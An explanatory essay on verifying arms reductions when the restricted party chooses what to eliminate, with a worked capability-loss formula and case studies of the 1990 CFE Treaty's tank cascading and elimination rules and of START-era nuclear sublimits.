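# Verifying reductions when the restricted party chooses what to eliminate

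## How an owner's choice can weaken a promised cut

A reduction agreement commits the holder of a dangerous asset to hold less of it. States have signed such agreements for warships, tanks, nuclear missiles, uranium centrifuges and chemical weapons, and the same design questions arise for AI chips and AI models. Most of these agreements fix how much must be eliminated, but many let the holder choose which items. That choice matters because the items in one category are rarely equal. A state that has promised to scrap a tenth of its missiles can comply fully by scrapping the oldest and least accurate ones, and remain nearly as dangerous as before.

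The restricted party, or owner, is the party that has promised to reduce, and the opponent is the party that the cut should reassure. Much of the practical experience comes from nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, and whoever designs the next treaty will work from that record. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last of those treaties has expired with nothing to replace it.

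### The steps of a verified reduction

In outline, a verified reduction goes like this:

1. Declare. The owner hands over a baseline declaration, its first full list of the items it holds. Caughley, in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a 2016 survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes such declarations as covering numbers, locations and technical details. They are the baseline for measuring everything that follows.
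2. Inspect the declaration. Inspectors visit some of the declared sites, often at short notice, and compare what they find with the list. A declaration is correct if the items on it match their descriptions, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Completeness is usually harder to establish. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, the International Atomic Energy Agency needed access to any place at any time to reconstruct what the country had done.
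3. Select. The agreement sets a ceiling, the most of a category that the owner may hold. The number of items that the owner must eliminate to get down to the ceiling is its reduction liability, a term that appears in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose text FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) hosts. Somebody then has to decide which items those are.
4. Eliminate under observation. The owner destroys or alters each chosen item by an agreed procedure, after which the item no longer counts. Altering an item so that it can no longer serve its limited purpose, without destroying it, is conversion. Owners can have latitude here too: under the rules in FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, any one of the agreed procedures is enough, and each state may carry it out with whatever technology it thinks fit.
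5. Update the list. Eliminated items come off and newly built ones go on. This is list revision, which also covers changes to the types on the list or to the values attached to them.
6. Check what remains. Inspectors confirm that the holding is at or below the ceiling, and some treaties also let them visit places where no limited items should be.

Inspectors check only a selection of the data, enough to give an acceptable chance of catching an inaccuracy, and rely on satellites and other intelligence for part of the rest.

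All of this can work perfectly and still reveal little about how much capability has gone, because that depends on step 3. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Concepts for multilateral verification of reductions in nuclear weapons* models warhead dismantlement in 14 steps and assumes a declaration at each. Verification there is meant to provide assurance that the owner has dismantled "a designated number or group" of weapons. That assurance is useful, but it doesn't cover whether the group was a good choice.

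### Who lists, who values, who picks

Agreements tend to treat listing the items, valuing them, and choosing which to eliminate as a single decision, though a different party could do each.

The owner nearly always does the listing, since nobody else knows what it holds. Inspectors can only test the list.

Valuing is easier to miss. It happens through the unit of account, the unit in which the agreement measures a cut (items, warheads, points, computing performance). Counting missiles, for example, treats every missile as worth the same. The Scowcroft Commission, which advised President Reagan on US strategic forces in 1983, wrote that it would be "destabilizing in the extreme" to equate the SS-18, a very large Soviet missile with many warheads, with a small single-warhead missile just because each is one missile (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles*). Time's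 *A New Approach to Arms Control* finds a similar flaw in SALT II, the US–Soviet treaty of 1979, which counted delivery vehicles just when warheads were becoming so numerous and accurate that the count was growing irrelevant.

The treaties counted delivery vehicles (missiles, submarines and bombers) and covered warheads only indirectly, through accounting rules. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the negotiators mostly wanted to rule out a surprise first strike, and a warhead in storage can't take part in one. Counting delivery vehicles made sense for that purpose but can be misleading for others.

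The owner usually chooses what to eliminate, often by explicit right. SALT II (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) let each party determine the composition of its total, subject to the treaty's other provisions. The 2002 Moscow Treaty (also at The American Presidency Project) and the 2010 *New START Treaty* (NTI) let each party determine the "composition and structure" of its strategic arms.

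The two sides' roles can be assigned in other ways. A 1984 plan had the opponent set point values and the owner choose what to eliminate, while Stephen Salter proposed that the owner set the values and the opponent choose.

### A force of 300 items

For example, an owner might hold 100 items of each of three types, X, Y and Z. Out of 100 points for the whole force, the owner gives the Xs 50, the Ys 30 and the Zs 20. The opponent scores them by the threat they pose to it, and gives the same three groups 60, 30 and 10. To the opponent, then, a single X is worth 0.6 points, a Y 0.3 and a Z 0.1.

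Now an agreement orders a 10% cut by count, which is 30 items. If the owner picks, it gives up 30 Zs, the items it values least. By its own valuation it loses 6% of its force, and the threat to the opponent falls by 3%. If somebody draws the 30 items at random instead, about ten of each type go and the threat falls by about 10%. (Chance matters a little here: roughly two draws in three would land between 9% and 11%.)

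If the owner chooses which items to eliminate, the agreement would have to require a cut of 100 items, a third of the force, to reduce the threat by 10%. Alternatively, it could add a sublimit, a lower ceiling on one especially capable type within the category. With X capped at 90, the owner would have to give up ten Xs but could choose Zs for the other 20 items, and the threat would fall by 8%.

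The table extends the count rule to deeper cuts, with no sublimit.

| Items eliminated | Threat removed, owner picks | Threat removed, random draw (average) | Retained share, owner picks | Loss from owner choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (10%) | 3% | 10% | 97% | 7 points |
| 100 (33%) | 10% | 33% | 90% | 23 points |
| 150 (50%) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 200 (67%) | 40% | 67% | 60% | 27 points |
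| 270 (90%) | 82% | 90% | 18% | 8 points |
| 300 (100%) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 points |

### The retained share in general

The retained share is the fraction of the original capability that is left after a reduction. Suppose a force has $N$ items and the owner must eliminate $k$ of them, so that the cut by count is $c = k/N$. Let $m$ be the average capability of all the items and $m_k$ the average capability of the $k$ weakest. An owner that keeps its best items retains

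$$R = 1 - c \cdot \frac{m_k}{m}$$

With a random draw the expected retained share is simply $1 - c$. The difference is what owner choice costs the opponent:

$$\text{loss} = c\left(1 - \frac{m_k}{m}\right)$$

In the example, the 30 weakest items average 0.1 points and the whole force averages a third of a point. The ratio is 0.3, so a 10% cut removes 3% of the threat.

The ratio $m_k/m$ cannot exceed 1, because the weakest items can't be stronger than average. It equals 1 when all the items are alike, in which case it makes no difference who picks. It also equals 1 when every item is eliminated, since the $k$ weakest items are then the whole force. Total bans therefore avoid this problem, though they have others, mainly to do with completeness.

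Between those extremes, the loss depends on how unequal the items are. Moving capability from a weak item to a stronger one, with the total unchanged, can only lower the average of the $k$ weakest or leave it unchanged. If the opponent rated the three types equally, an owner-picked 10% cut would remove 10% of the threat. With ratings of 60, 30 and 10 it removes 3%, and with ratings of 90, 9 and 1 it would remove 0.3%. The share of capability in the weakest fraction $c$ of the items is a point on a Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe how income is distributed.

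The absolute loss grows as long as the next item eliminated is weaker than average, then shrinks. In the example, it starts to shrink after 200 items, when the Ys run out. Relative to the promised cut, the loss is largest for small cuts. A 10% cut delivers less than a third of the promised reduction, while a two-thirds cut delivers 60%.

The formula assumes that capabilities add up, so that losing an item reduces the total by the same amount whatever else the owner holds. This is a simplification for weapons that work together. The formula also assumes that the owner ranks its items in the same order as the opponent does. If the rankings differ, the formula gives the maximum threat the owner could retain, and the actual threat may be lower. For example, an owner that regarded its Xs as a burden would give those up first, and a 10% cut would then reduce the threat by 18%. Owner choice therefore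 hurts the opponent only to the extent that the two sides value the same items.

### Why agreements let the owner choose

The most basic reason to let the owner choose is that it must consent to the cut. As Caughley observes, nobody can take a nuclear-armed state's weapons against its will, so such states will have to agree to whatever procedure eliminates them. A 3% reduction in threat that the owner accepts is better than an 18% reduction that it refuses. The Scowcroft Commission similarly wrote in its report, excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2024), that an agreement should realistically recognise that each side will want to configure its own forces.

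Secrecy also makes it hard for an outsider to choose well. The outsider would have to know which items are the good ones, and for weapons that means knowing about accuracy, reliability and weak points. The United States and Britain have studied warhead monitoring together since 2000. According to Caughley's summary, they learned that the monitoring side must get enough data to confirm a declaration, while the host must be sure that its most sensitive information stays protected. They thought this balance achievable but difficult. Ranking weapons by quality would presumably take more information than confirming that they exist, so it would make the balance harder to achieve.

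The same programme found that safety and security procedures for dismantlement have to be rigorous and are hard to change. An owner knows which items it can safely move and take apart, and in what order. A list drawn up by its opponent might ignore this.

An owner that chooses its own cuts can also save money by retiring the items that cost the most to keep for the least use. This helps the owner more than the opponent, since items no longer worth their upkeep are often the ones that contributed least to the threat. Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, was scathing about pursuing lower numbers for their own sake, but Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes him conceding that saving money is a legitimate reason for cuts.

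One argument for letting owners choose is that they can move to forces that threaten others less. The Scowcroft Commission wanted both sides to shift over time from a few large missiles with many warheads to more launchers with fewer warheads on each. An attacker can destroy many warheads by hitting one large missile in a known silo, so the missile is a tempting target and its owner has reason to fire it early. The commission thought that encouraging less vulnerable deployments mattered more than quickly reducing the number of warheads. It also expected simple aggregate limits to last longer than detailed ones "whose ultimate consequences cannot be confidently anticipated", according to the text from NIPP. Negotiators who specify which items must go may guess wrong about which ones will matter in ten years.

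The stability argument for owner choice seems right as far as it goes, but an owner free to restructure its forces can also make them worse. The commission saw this risk, so it wanted "appropriate counting rules" alongside the freedom. A September 1983 letter to General Scowcroft, in the Reagan Library (1983), more specifically called for annual reduction rules that create incentives in favour of stabilising systems, particularly small single-warhead missiles. The owner would still choose what to eliminate, but the rules would discourage it from keeping the dangerous items. The argument therefore depends on valuing the items correctly, and it gives little support to a plain count, which treats keeping an X the same as keeping a Z.

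Schelling might have put less weight on the arithmetic. He complained that negotiators had turned from the character of weapons to their numbers, when what mattered was that each side's weapons should be neither vulnerable to a first strike nor capable of one. Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk piece, largely agreed but thought numbers still mattered, both because they indicate nuclear danger and because reducing them helps to preserve the non-proliferation treaty. A cut that takes only the Zs would count as progress by Krepon's measure but might do nothing to address Schelling's concern.

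### Keeping the best items is not cheating

An owner that scraps 30 Zs and keeps every X has complied, using a right that the treaty gave it and that its opponent knew about when signing. Cheating would mean leaving items off the declaration, describing them falsely, faking an elimination, or secretly building past the ceiling. Inspections exist to catch and deter these violations, and they would find nothing wrong with the 30 Zs.

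An owner that complies with a loose agreement can leave its opponent facing a greater threat than one that violates a stricter agreement. Suppose the stricter agreement required the owner of the example force to give up ten items of each type, but the owner secretly kept the ten Xs. The threat would still fall by 4%, compared with 3% if the owner honestly met the looser agreement. More inspectors might find the ten hidden Xs, but they could not increase the 3% reduction, which would require a different unit of account, a sublimit or having someone else choose the items.

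How much attention the parties give either kind of shortfall depends partly on what they fear. New START has no layers of sublimits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), the design is simpler partly because the two sides were then less worried about preventing possible evasion than about maintaining cooperation and openness.

Unequal items also complicate how good inspection has to be. Caughley quotes the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat on two schools of thought. Some people accept that inspectors will miss violations too small to matter, while others regard any violation as intolerable, whatever its military significance. The first school has to measure a tolerable miss by capability rather than by the number of items. Six undeclared Zs pose the same threat as one undeclared X, so inspectors who can reliably notice six missing items of any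 type may still overlook five Xs, which are worth as much to the opponent as the 30 Zs that the owner gave up.

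## Tanks and artillery under the 1990 Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty

Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, countries chose which of their own weapons to eliminate, on a very large scale. The 16 members of NATO and the six of the Warsaw Pact, the alliance led by the Soviet Union, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. They agreed on equal ceilings for five categories of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, to make a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe much harder.

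### Ceilings, liabilities and the schedule

The table's ceilings come from the Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty. Its holdings and liabilities come from the Federation's *Reduction Years*, a chapter from a history of how the parties carried out the treaty. Armoured combat vehicles are troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and lighter vehicles with heavy guns.

| Category | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO held | NATO had to eliminate | Warsaw Pact held | Warsaw Pact had to eliminate |
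|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

NATO had to eliminate more than its alliance-wide ceilings required because its members set themselves national ceilings that added up to less. For tanks, the national ceilings totalled 19,142. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, a commentary on three of the treaty's articles, each alliance's total was divided among its members to make one identifiable state answerable for any breach. No state could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined limit, or 13,300 tanks.

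The United States, for example, declared 5,904 tanks in Europe and had a ceiling of 4,006, so its reduction liability was 1,898, the minimum the treaty allowed.

States had 40 months from 17 July 1992 to complete their reductions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each state had to eliminate 25% of its excess in the first 16 months, another 35% in the next 12 and the last 40% in the final 12. The percentages applied to each category separately, so eliminating extra howitzers did not count toward the tank schedule. The phases kept states from leaving everything to the end but did not require them to eliminate better equipment early, so a state could eliminate its worst remaining tanks first throughout the 40 months.

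The negotiators did set sublimits on some types of armoured combat vehicle. Of an alliance's 30,000, at most 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament vehicles, and at most 1,500 could be heavy armament vehicles. For tanks, the treaty restricted location and readiness but had no sublimit on quality like those that nuclear treaties placed on especially dangerous missiles. At most 16,500 of an alliance's 20,000 tanks could be in active units, and the rest had to be kept in fenced storage sites. Apart from a small allowance for maintenance, a state had to give 42 days' notice before removing them. It could still choose which tanks to store, and could swap them later if it notified the other parties, so it could keep its best tanks in active units.

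### Which tanks to destroy

The treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate 360 degrees. Any vehicle that meets this definition counts as one tank, regardless of its age. Article VIII sets how many items a state must eliminate in each category and the methods it may use, but the state chooses which items to eliminate.

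The drafters plainly expected owners to offer their worst equipment. A state could eliminate only items it had declared present in the treaty area at signature. According to the federation's commentary, this kept states from importing "decrepit" equipment just to destroy it. States could still eliminate decrepit equipment that was already there.

NATO governments were open about how they would use their freedom to choose which weapons to eliminate. In March 1990, eight months before the signing, Archie Hamilton, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the alliance was looking at passing weapons from one member to another so that "the less efficient items currently in service" would go first, according to Hansard (1990). He said in the same answer that NATO would comply fully and that it had to keep an effective defence. He was right that it could do both. The weakness of a cut by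 count is that a party can comply fully while keeping its most effective weapons.

German unification made NATO's reductions easier still. Most of the 12,914 items NATO had to eliminate had belonged to East Germany, whose arsenal passed to a NATO member in October 1990. Germany alone had 2,967 tanks above its ceiling, half of the alliance's total excess. NATO had never planned to fight with these tanks, so losing them presumably weakened it very little.

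### How a liability moved between allies

Nor did the United States have to destroy the tanks it held above its ceiling. It could give them to an ally, which NATO called "cascading". The treaty's rule for this, in paragraph 8 of Article VIII, works as follows:

1. The donor hands over a tank, and its holding and its liability each fall by one.
2. If the recipient is below its ceiling, it notifies the other parties of a larger holding, and nobody has to destroy anything.
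3. If the recipient is already at its ceiling, its own liability rises by one. It must now destroy a tank, but it can choose any of its tanks that it declared in 1990.

An ally at its ceiling therefore had good reason to accept, because it gained a newer tank and lost an older one, and the alliance could report the required number of eliminations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the donor wanted to avoid the cost of destruction while modernising and standardising equipment across NATO. The federation's figures, rearranged here by recipient, come from a Pentagon report of August 1994.

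| Recipient | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1,017 (US 932, Germany 85) | 534 (US 250, Germany 187, Italy 97) | 203 (US 72, Germany 131) |
| Greece | 840 (US 671, Netherlands 169) | 350 (US 150, Germany 200) | 255 (US 84, Netherlands 171) |
| Spain | 311 (US) | 100 (US) | 24 (US) |
| Denmark | 110 (Germany) | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | 92 (Germany) | 136 (US) | 0 |
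| Portugal | 80 (US) | 154 (Germany 50, Netherlands 104) | 0 |
| Total | 2,450 | 1,274 | 482 |

Comparing the tank holdings that the recipients declared in November 1990 with their original ceilings gives an estimate of how many older tanks they had to destroy to make room. Another chapter from the Federation of American Scientists lists the declared holdings.

| Recipient | Declared in 1990 | Received | Ceiling | Tanks to eliminate |
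|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 2,888 | 1,017 | 2,795 | 1,110 |
| Greece | 1,725 | 840 | 1,735 | 830 |
| Spain | 854 | 311 | 794 | 371 |
| Denmark | 419 | 110 | 353 | 176 |
| Norway | 205 | 92 | 170 | 127 |
| Portugal | 146 | 80 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 6,237 | 2,450 | 6,147 | 2,614 |

Without any transfers, these states would have had to eliminate 254 tanks. The transfers raised that number by 2,360, so the states had to destroy another tank for nearly every one they received.

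Armoured combat vehicles were different. Turkey, Greece, Spain and Portugal were far enough below their ceilings to absorb everything they received, and only Norway went over, by 57 vehicles. On these figures, 1,217 of the 1,274 vehicles changed hands without anyone having to destroy a replacement. Turkey could likewise absorb all 203 of its artillery pieces, while Greece and Spain had no room for theirs. For tanks, then, transfers changed which items NATO destroyed. For armoured vehicles they mostly reduced how many it destroyed. (The estimate assumes that no recipient changed its ceiling or its other holdings in the meantime, which some may have done.)

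#### Figures that don't match

The American figures are hard to reconcile. The United States gave away 1,994 tanks, 96 more than its liability. It also had 639 old M-47 tanks destroyed, 632 at Buccino in Italy and seven at a US Army depot at Germersheim in Germany. The total of 2,633 exceeds the liability by 735. Subtracting it from the 5,904 tanks the United States had declared leaves 3,271, far below the ceiling of 4,006 that the transfers and destruction supposedly enabled it to reach.

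The federation's history doesn't explain the gap. A misprint seems unlikely, since the other categories have the same pattern: 636 armoured vehicles were given away against a liability of 375, and 184 artillery pieces were given away or destroyed against a liability of 109. The most likely explanation is that the liability was only a minimum. States could also bring other equipment into Europe during the reduction period, as long as they were below their ceilings at the end, so some of the tanks that left may have been replaced.

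The plan for the transfers called for 2,578 tanks, 1,114 armoured vehicles and 180 artillery pieces. The history describes the result as only slightly different, yet the number of artillery pieces rose to 482. The United States supplied exactly 180 of these, so the planning figure may have left out the other donors.

Outside counts vary too. In October 1993 the British government said Turkey had received 837 tanks and Greece 843 (Hansard (1993)). Three months earlier, *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block (1993)) had quoted higher figures of 1,057 and 916 from the British American Security Information Council, a think-tank.

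#### What the recipients gained

The federation's table gives quantities but not models for both the transferred tanks and the overall total, so it can't be used to estimate the retained share. The models on record fit Hamilton's description. The tanks the United States destroyed itself were M-47s, a design from the early 1950s. In 2024 the Turkish army was still using M60s and M48s, both later American designs, while it waited for the Turkish-built Altay (SETA (2024)). Some of these may have arrived through cascading, but SETA doesn't trace their origin. It is even less clear which models Turkey and Greece scrapped in exchange.

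Officials openly acknowledged that the transfers strengthened NATO forces. Block quotes a NATO source who said in August 1992 that they would "significantly improve Turkey's fighting capability", and in 1995 a British minister told the House of Lords that cascading let NATO "maximise its defence capabilities" (Hansard (1995)). Some parties ended up with stronger ground forces than they had started with, even though the treaty's purpose was reduction.

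Block's article criticized this for a different reason. Greece and Turkey had a long-running dispute in the Aegean, and war in the former Yugoslavia was threatening to spread towards them. Independent experts told Block that both countries were apparently keeping their old equipment as the new arrived. That charge was probably premature, as he was writing in July 1993 and the first phase of reductions ran until November. By November 1995, according to the federation's history, every NATO state had met its reduction goals. But the concern about arming two rivals applies even if both met their deadlines, because national ceilings limited how many tanks each could hold but not how good they were.

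### How inspectors checked elimination

Foreign inspectors could attend any elimination inside the treaty area. The host had no right to refuse them, and these visits, unlike ordinary inspections of military units, had no quota. To keep inspection manageable, the treaty limited each state to 20 elimination sites at a time, and to two during the first 120 days, when inspectors were busy checking the baseline declarations.

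The required damage was specific. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty's reduction protocol explains that the aim was to remove a tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection. A crew that destroyed a tank by cutting had to:

- take off the turret and cut or otherwise disable the breech;
- cut the gun tube in two, no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring;
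- cut through one of the trunnions, the pivots on which the gun tilts, and its mount;
- cut two sections out of the rim of the opening on which the turret sits;
- cut away the parts of both hull sides that hold the final drives, which turn the tracks.

Inspectors could check each cut with a tape measure. Crews eliminating artillery had to destroy both the tube and the breech, because on some guns a surviving breech could have gone back into service with a replacement tube.

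The owner could decide for each tank whether to cut it, blow it up, crush it or smash it. Most states used cutting torches, while Poland dropped an eight-ton wrecking ball on much of its equipment. Owners could instead turn a few items into static displays, ground targets or civilian machines such as bulldozers. An item stopped counting toward the owner's holdings only after the owner had completed the procedure and notified the other parties.

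Owners could also keep any component that the protocol didn't require them to destroy. Several states insisted on salvaging aircraft wings, so only the fuselage had to be destroyed. Before giving up its weakest aircraft, an owner could therefore strip them for spares to use in the aircraft it kept.

The rule most relevant to owner choice required each item to arrive as a "complete assembly". An armoured combat vehicle, for instance, needed its hull and any turret and main gun joined together. Without this rule, a state could have collected a hull from one wreck and a turret from another, claimed that it had taken a vehicle apart for transport, and got credit for eliminating something that hadn't existed as a weapon for years.

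The complete-assembly rule confirms that the owner gave up a whole vehicle, but not that the vehicle worked. The parts required for an armoured combat vehicle don't include an engine, so a vehicle that hadn't moved for a decade could presumably count in full. Inspectors in the treaty area could be very confident about how many items a state had destroyed and could see which models they were, but had no grounds to object to the state's selection.

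### The equipment beyond the Urals

The largest loophole was that the treaty did not cover equipment east of the Urals. On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, the delegations exchanged baseline declarations in Vienna, and the Soviet figures were much lower than expected. US officials told President Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had destroyed, exported or converted some of the equipment and had moved much of the rest east of the Urals. The number of Soviet sites and units open to inspection also fell, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

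The Soviet government later reported in its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) that it had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces between January 1989 and the signing. It had used 8,000 of the tanks to re-equip units in the east and put the other 8,400 into storage.

The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks against a ceiling of 13,150, so it had to eliminate about 7,500. If the 16,400 tanks had stayed in Europe, it would have had to eliminate nearly 24,000. The withdrawals broke no obligation, since the treaty didn't yet exist. A congressional text in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* attributes them partly to unilateral Soviet cuts and agreements with Eastern European governments, and partly to a wish to avoid the treaty's destruction requirements.

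The Soviet military had also reassigned some equipment within the treaty area to naval infantry, coastal defence and the rocket forces, then argued, with less justification, that the treaty didn't cover these branches. NATO states answered that the treaty covered any tank in the area, whoever operated it. Several governments held up ratification over both issues.

On 14 June 1991 Moscow settled the disputes over its equipment with two pledges. The first was legally binding. It capped the equipment of the naval infantry and coastal defence forces and required matching eliminations. The second was only politically binding. It promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995. These 14,500 items were about a quarter of the equipment Moscow had moved there.

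The second pledge gave Moscow even more choice over what to eliminate than the treaty did. *Reduction Years* describes the pledge as covering the transferred equipment, but in the statement Moscow promised to eliminate items "from among" the limited categories beyond the Urals. The army could therefore keep every tank that had come from Europe and scrap older ones that had been in Siberia all along. Moscow even envisaged using the stored arrivals to replace obsolete equipment as it wore out. Other states got no right to inspect. Moscow promised them "sufficient visible evidence", which in practice meant leaving the results where satellites could see them.

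Russia inherited the pledge, but by the end of 1995 it had destroyed only 1,264 of the 6,000 tanks, 685 of the armoured vehicles and 3,453 of the artillery pieces, according to the Jamestown Foundation. General Dmitri Kharchenko asked for three more years because of the cost. He added that the equipment posed no military threat because weather and neglect had already made it effectively useless, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

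The treaty's first review conference, in May 1996, largely accepted this. Russia made a new declaration with a deadline of 2000 and promised documentary evidence of each elimination. It would display tanks and armoured vehicles that had stood outdoors, with their hatches and engine covers open, and foreign experts could examine them at their own expense before they were scrapped. The Russian statement included the condition "on the availability of financial resources". Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997) includes the chairman's statement that this phrase didn't affect other arms control obligations.

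This was a much weaker standard than the one west of the Urals, where even a rusty tank needed every prescribed cut. It was probably the best available, since the pledge carried no inspection rights. An army short of money had little reason to restore thousands of rotting tanks, but the ones it had left out in the rain for years were likely to be those it valued least. The 1996 judgement covered only whether the chosen equipment was unusable, and left open whether eliminating it had reduced Russian strength.

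Russia needed more time to destroy the tanks than even the extended deadline allowed. NATO agreed that Russia could temporarily count up to 2,300 armoured combat vehicles in place of tanks, without reducing the eventual total of 6,000. Russia announced in June 2003 that it had finished, and the allies confirmed it (Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*).

### Keeping the lists current

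After the baseline declaration, the parties exchanged new data every year on the structure of their forces and the equipment they held. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2016) that the treaty's counting rules restricted what the totals covered. The ceilings excluded, among other things, items still in production, museum pieces, equipment awaiting export and some vehicles of internal security forces. If a state reported unusually many exempt items in more than two successive years, the others could ask it to explain.

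Parties had to give numbers by type in their notifications about storage sites and decommissioned equipment, so the other parties could follow some changes in the quality of a force. They had no right to stop those changes.

A separate protocol listed the existing types of equipment, such as models of tank, that belonged in each category. The parties could update this list through their standing body, the Joint Consultative Group. Updates didn't count as amendments to the treaty, so the parties didn't have to ratify a change whenever someone introduced a new model. The treaty also defined the categories in general terms. For example, any future wheeled vehicle that otherwise met the definition of a battle tank would count as one.

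Revising the list could settle whether a type counted, but a new tank still counted the same as an old M-47, so states could modernise freely within their ceilings by replacing old tanks one for one. States could also reduce their holdings more easily by modifying some vehicles so that they no longer counted. The Soviet MT-LB troop carrier, for instance, stopped counting if its owner modified it so that it could no longer carry an infantry squad.

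The collapse of the Soviet Union tested the lists more severely than any new tank did. Eight successor states had territory in the treaty area, and in May 1992 they met in Tashkent to divide up the equipment and the ceilings. Their first declarations that December fell short of the original Soviet liability by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles. Non-government forces held some equipment, and some was scrap that departing Russian troops had left and nobody wanted to claim. Declaring a wreck would have raised the new owner's holding and its liability together, so the owner would have gained nothing and had to pay to cut the wreck up. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, wanted credit for equipment destroyed in battle, but the treaty had no provision for that.

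By November 1994 the shortfall in tanks had fallen to 539, while the shortfall in armoured vehicles had grown to 1,394. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Russia all announced in autumn 1995 that they couldn't meet all their obligations on time, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. But as a group, the former Soviet states were below their ceilings in every category that November.

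### Where the treaty stands now

The ceilings soon stopped being the main constraint. By 1999 NATO, including its three new members, held 64,091 treaty-limited items against an entitlement of 89,026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Endgame* (1999). The alliance was then proposing national ceilings that totalled 80,472, still well above its holdings. NATO later credited the treaty with about 60,000 eliminations and more than 3,500 inspections, and claimed that the reductions had virtually removed the capability for large offensives. That claim is easier to accept for the Warsaw Pact, which had to give up 40% of its tanks and then dissolved, than for NATO, which had upgraded several members' forces.

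In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version that replaced the alliance totals with national and territorial ceilings. It never came into force, because NATO members wouldn't ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007 and, according to NTI, stopped providing data and accepting inspections that December.

Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, and the NATO parties announced within hours that they would suspend the treaty (TRT World's *NATO formally suspends Cold War-era security treaty after Russia pullout*). Turkey's suspension followed in April 2024. SETA expected Turkey to stay within the old limits anyway because it would lack the budget and manpower to exceed them. Ukraine has since suspended the 1996 agreement that set separate limits for the Odesa region (Antena 3's *Zelenski suspendă prevederile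 tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*). A March 2025 paper from oiip, an Austrian institute, calls the CFE Treaty defunct but suggests that its definitions, categories and procedures could be used in a comprehensive ceasefire in Ukraine.

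## Strategic nuclear missiles from START to New START

A state could meet its CFE tank ceiling and keep all its best tanks, because the treaty had no sublimit for higher-quality tanks. By contrast, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on sublimits for the most capable types of long-range nuclear weapons in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). Later negotiators dropped these sublimits, and from 2002 each side could meet its ceiling with any mix of the three kinds of delivery vehicle: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers.

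| Treaty | Main ceilings for each side | Limits on particular types | What the owner could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF (1987) | Zero | The whole class | Nothing |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 delivery vehicles, 6,000 attributed warheads | Heavy ICBMs, mobile ICBMs, ballistic missiles as a group | The mix, within the sublimits |
| START II (1993, never in force) | 3,000–3,500 warheads | No ICBMs with several warheads; sublimit on submarine warheads | The mix, within tighter sublimits |
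| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700–2,200 warheads | None | The mix, and which warheads to count |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 800 launchers and bombers in all | None | The mix |

### Halving the heavy missiles

START I gave each side seven years to get down to 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty*. The interim ceilings were 2,100 vehicles and 9,150 warheads after three years, and 1,900 vehicles and 7,950 warheads after five.

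The parties calculated the warhead total by attributing an agreed, fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplying it by the number of missiles of that type in service. A Trident II, an American submarine missile, counted as eight warheads even if it carried four. For a new type, the number was at least the most warheads that the owner had released, or simulated releasing, in a single flight test, so an owner couldn't test a missile with ten warheads and declare it with three.

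START counted bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles normally counted as ten warheads, though it could carry 20, and a nuclear bomber without them counted as one. The retired American diplomat Steven Pifer explains in *New START* (2010) that the United States had pushed for this discount because bombers are slow, can turn back and have to get past air defences. The 1983 letter to General Scowcroft had called for rules of this sort, under which a country used up less of its ceiling if it kept weapons less suited to a surprise attack.

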